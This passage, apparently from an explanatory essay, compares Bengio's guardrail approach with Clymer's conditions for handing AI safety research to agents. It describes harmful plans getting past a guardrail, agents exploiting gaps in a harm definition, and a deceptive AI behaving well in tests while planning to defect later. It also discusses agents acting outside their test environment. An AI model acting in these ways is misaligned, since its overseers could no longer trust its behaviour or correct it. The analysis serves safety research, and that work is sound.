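| Steps in each harmful plan | 1,000 plans considered | 1,000,000 plans considered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.00001% | 0.01% |

Long harmful plans remain very hard to get past the guardrail, which supports Bengio's argument. Short ones are easier, and sometimes one command is enough to do serious damage. A plan's length also adds little protection if one mistaken belief leads the guardrail to approve every step. Training the planner to avoid uncertain areas should reduce the danger, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

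Gaps in the definition of harm would also matter more with an agent. Bengio and colleagues write that defining harm well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. The Predictor doesn't need such a definition, because only the guardrail uses it. An agent that searches for ways to achieve a user's goal will tend to find harmful actions that fall just outside the definition. Weighing several readings of the definition, as Bengio proposes, helps with ambiguity but not with a harm that no reading covers.

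An agent also needs something safe to do when the guardrail blocks an action. The published safety argument assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's records to a new database may leave both copies unusable. Bengio and colleagues accept that an agentic system needs a conservative default action.

The requirement that the scaffold follow explicit, audited criteria is useful but limited. Anyone can audit a one-line criterion such as "choose the plan most likely to succeed", but reading it doesn't tell them which plan the scaffold will choose.

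### Reasons to move and reasons to stay

Bengio regards the guardrail as a way to gain time, because it leaves an untrusted agent in place. Companies will keep building agents, so a safe agent is more likely than an adviser to replace dangerous ones. Another reason to move to an agent, taken from the 2025 plan, is that people may need a safe agent to protect them from a rogue one.

The argument from defence depends on how much better an agent would be than people with a good adviser. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack by a rogue system. People with an adviser would fail to stop it half the time, and a defensive agent would fail a fifth of the time. The agent then reduces the risk of disaster from 5 to 2 per cent, so it is worth building only if it adds less than 3 percentage points of risk itself. An agent with Bengio's guarantee would easily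 meet this condition, but one with an unproven scaffold might not. Narrow agents that only block connections or repair software might also provide much of the benefit.

Keep The Future Human, a website that opposes building artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, argues for never going beyond passive oracles, narrow systems and general systems of no more than human ability, which it says would already be hugely useful. It adds that developers could combine AI components with ordinary software in ways that people can monitor, provided that no single component comes close to general intelligence. A scaffolded agent has a similar structure, but its predictor would probably break this condition if trained at the scale of the leading models.

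Misuse is another reason for caution. Bengio now thinks that a small group using AI to establish a dictatorship is probably a greater danger than accidental loss of control. A capable agent is more useful to such a group than a predictor is, even if the agent never deceives anyone. Someone could also remove the guardrail or tell the agent to look after itself. Bengio's guarantee doesn't cover either kind of misuse.

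Staying at the adviser or guardrail stage may be harder than it sounds. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer imagines agents completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day while a person still approves their work. That is one approval every 8.6 seconds, day and night. The person can formally veto the work but can't know what they are approving. A laboratory that intends to stay with an adviser therefore has to limit how much work it lets AI do, as well as keep a person in charge.

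### Conditions for handing over safety work

Clymer says that a developer has "passed the buck" when AI agents do most of its software research on AI and human oversight makes little difference to safety. He thinks that doing this improves safety if two conditions hold:

- **Capability.** The agents are better than the people they replace at everything the task requires. Researchers would use them for months and test them aggressively. For example, they could remove the AI safety research of 2024 from an agent's training data and ask it to rediscover the results.
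- **Trust.** The agents are more trustworthy than those people. They must be about as safe as they appear, and remain so until the task is finished.

Clymer expects trust to be harder to establish, and gives four arguments that a developer could combine. The agents may be roughly aligned and work to stay that way. Automatic checks, in which agents monitor each other, may stop disloyal ones from doing harm. Agents under human control may already have done so much research on whether to hand over that more human work would add little. Rewards and penalties may give agents the same reasons to behave well that people have. Clymer would much rather rely on alignment than on automatic checks, which he regards as an extra layer of defence.

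He compares AI agents with people, which makes his standard easier to meet than Bengio's, but the comparison can be misleading. Suppose each of 200 researchers has a one in 1,000 chance of being a saboteur. There is an 18 per cent chance that the team includes at least one, but virtually no chance that it consists only of saboteurs. If 200 copies of one AI replace them, and that AI has the same one in 1,000 chance, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that every member of the team is a saboteur, leaving nobody to raise the alarm. Giving agents different goals, as Clymer suggests, would help, but developers would also have to show that the goals really differ.

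Clymer, Bengio and Carlsmith agree on some conditions for moving to an agent. The system must be good at the particular work it takes over, so success at coding isn't enough to let it judge safety. Good behaviour in tests isn't enough either, because a deceptive system could wait until later to misbehave. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* considers an AI that performs six-month tasks safely while planning to defect once it is responsible for creating its successor. It suggests that such thoughts might be detectable, but this is still a hope rather than a method. All three would also start with uses that people can check. Bengio would build a guardrail before an agent, and Clymer would hand over to systems well below superintelligence. Carlsmith, who hopes to use agents for alignment research, would automate empirical research before conceptual research.

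### What remains a matter of judgement

People who accept these conditions can still disagree about how much evidence is enough. In a discussion with Wiblin, Bengio asked for something like 99.999 per cent confidence that a system near superintelligence is not deceptive. Wiblin suggested that 99 per cent might be enough, because AI could also reduce other risks. Testing alone can't establish Bengio's figure, since by the rule of three it would take about 300,000 independently trained systems, none of them deceptive. That confidence has to come from an argument about training, and people have to judge whether the argument's assumptions are true.

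A safety case can show which assumptions matter most. Suppose the case for a scaffolded agent rests on five independent claims:

1. The predictor's estimates are close to the posterior, even for actions that a search selects.
2. The posterior recognises the dangers that matter.
3. The definition of harm covers them.
4. The scaffold works as its designers intended.
5. People can stop the agent in time.

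If the laboratory is 90 per cent sure of the claim about the posterior and 98 per cent sure of each of the others, it can be about 83 per cent sure that all five are true. Raising the other four to 99.9 per cent would increase that figure only to about 90 per cent. Further work should therefore go into the claim about the posterior, which the theorems of Bengio and colleagues leave open. The risk of harm is lower than the chance that a claim is false, because a false claim wouldn't always lead to harm.

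Clymer suggests writing such a case so that each claim states its assumptions and people can check each one separately. Reviewers could then check a sample of the argument and have others plant errors to see whether they catch them. This makes a long case manageable, but reviewers could miss a false assumption that many parts rely on, as Bowkis and colleagues warn about automated research in general.

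A laboratory also has to weigh the danger of moving to an agent against the danger of waiting. Bengio expects an agentic Scientist AI to take "more years than months", and 80,000 Hours reports that critics think the approach may arrive too late to matter. Pressure to move will probably grow as rivals release stronger agents, even if the evidence that moving is safe hasn't improved. The laboratory should decide in advance which results would justify the next stage, which would require a return to an earlier one, and who can order the change. For example, it could agree that if a scaffolded agent acts outside its test environment without permission even once, the predictor goes back to being a guardrail until people have found the cause.
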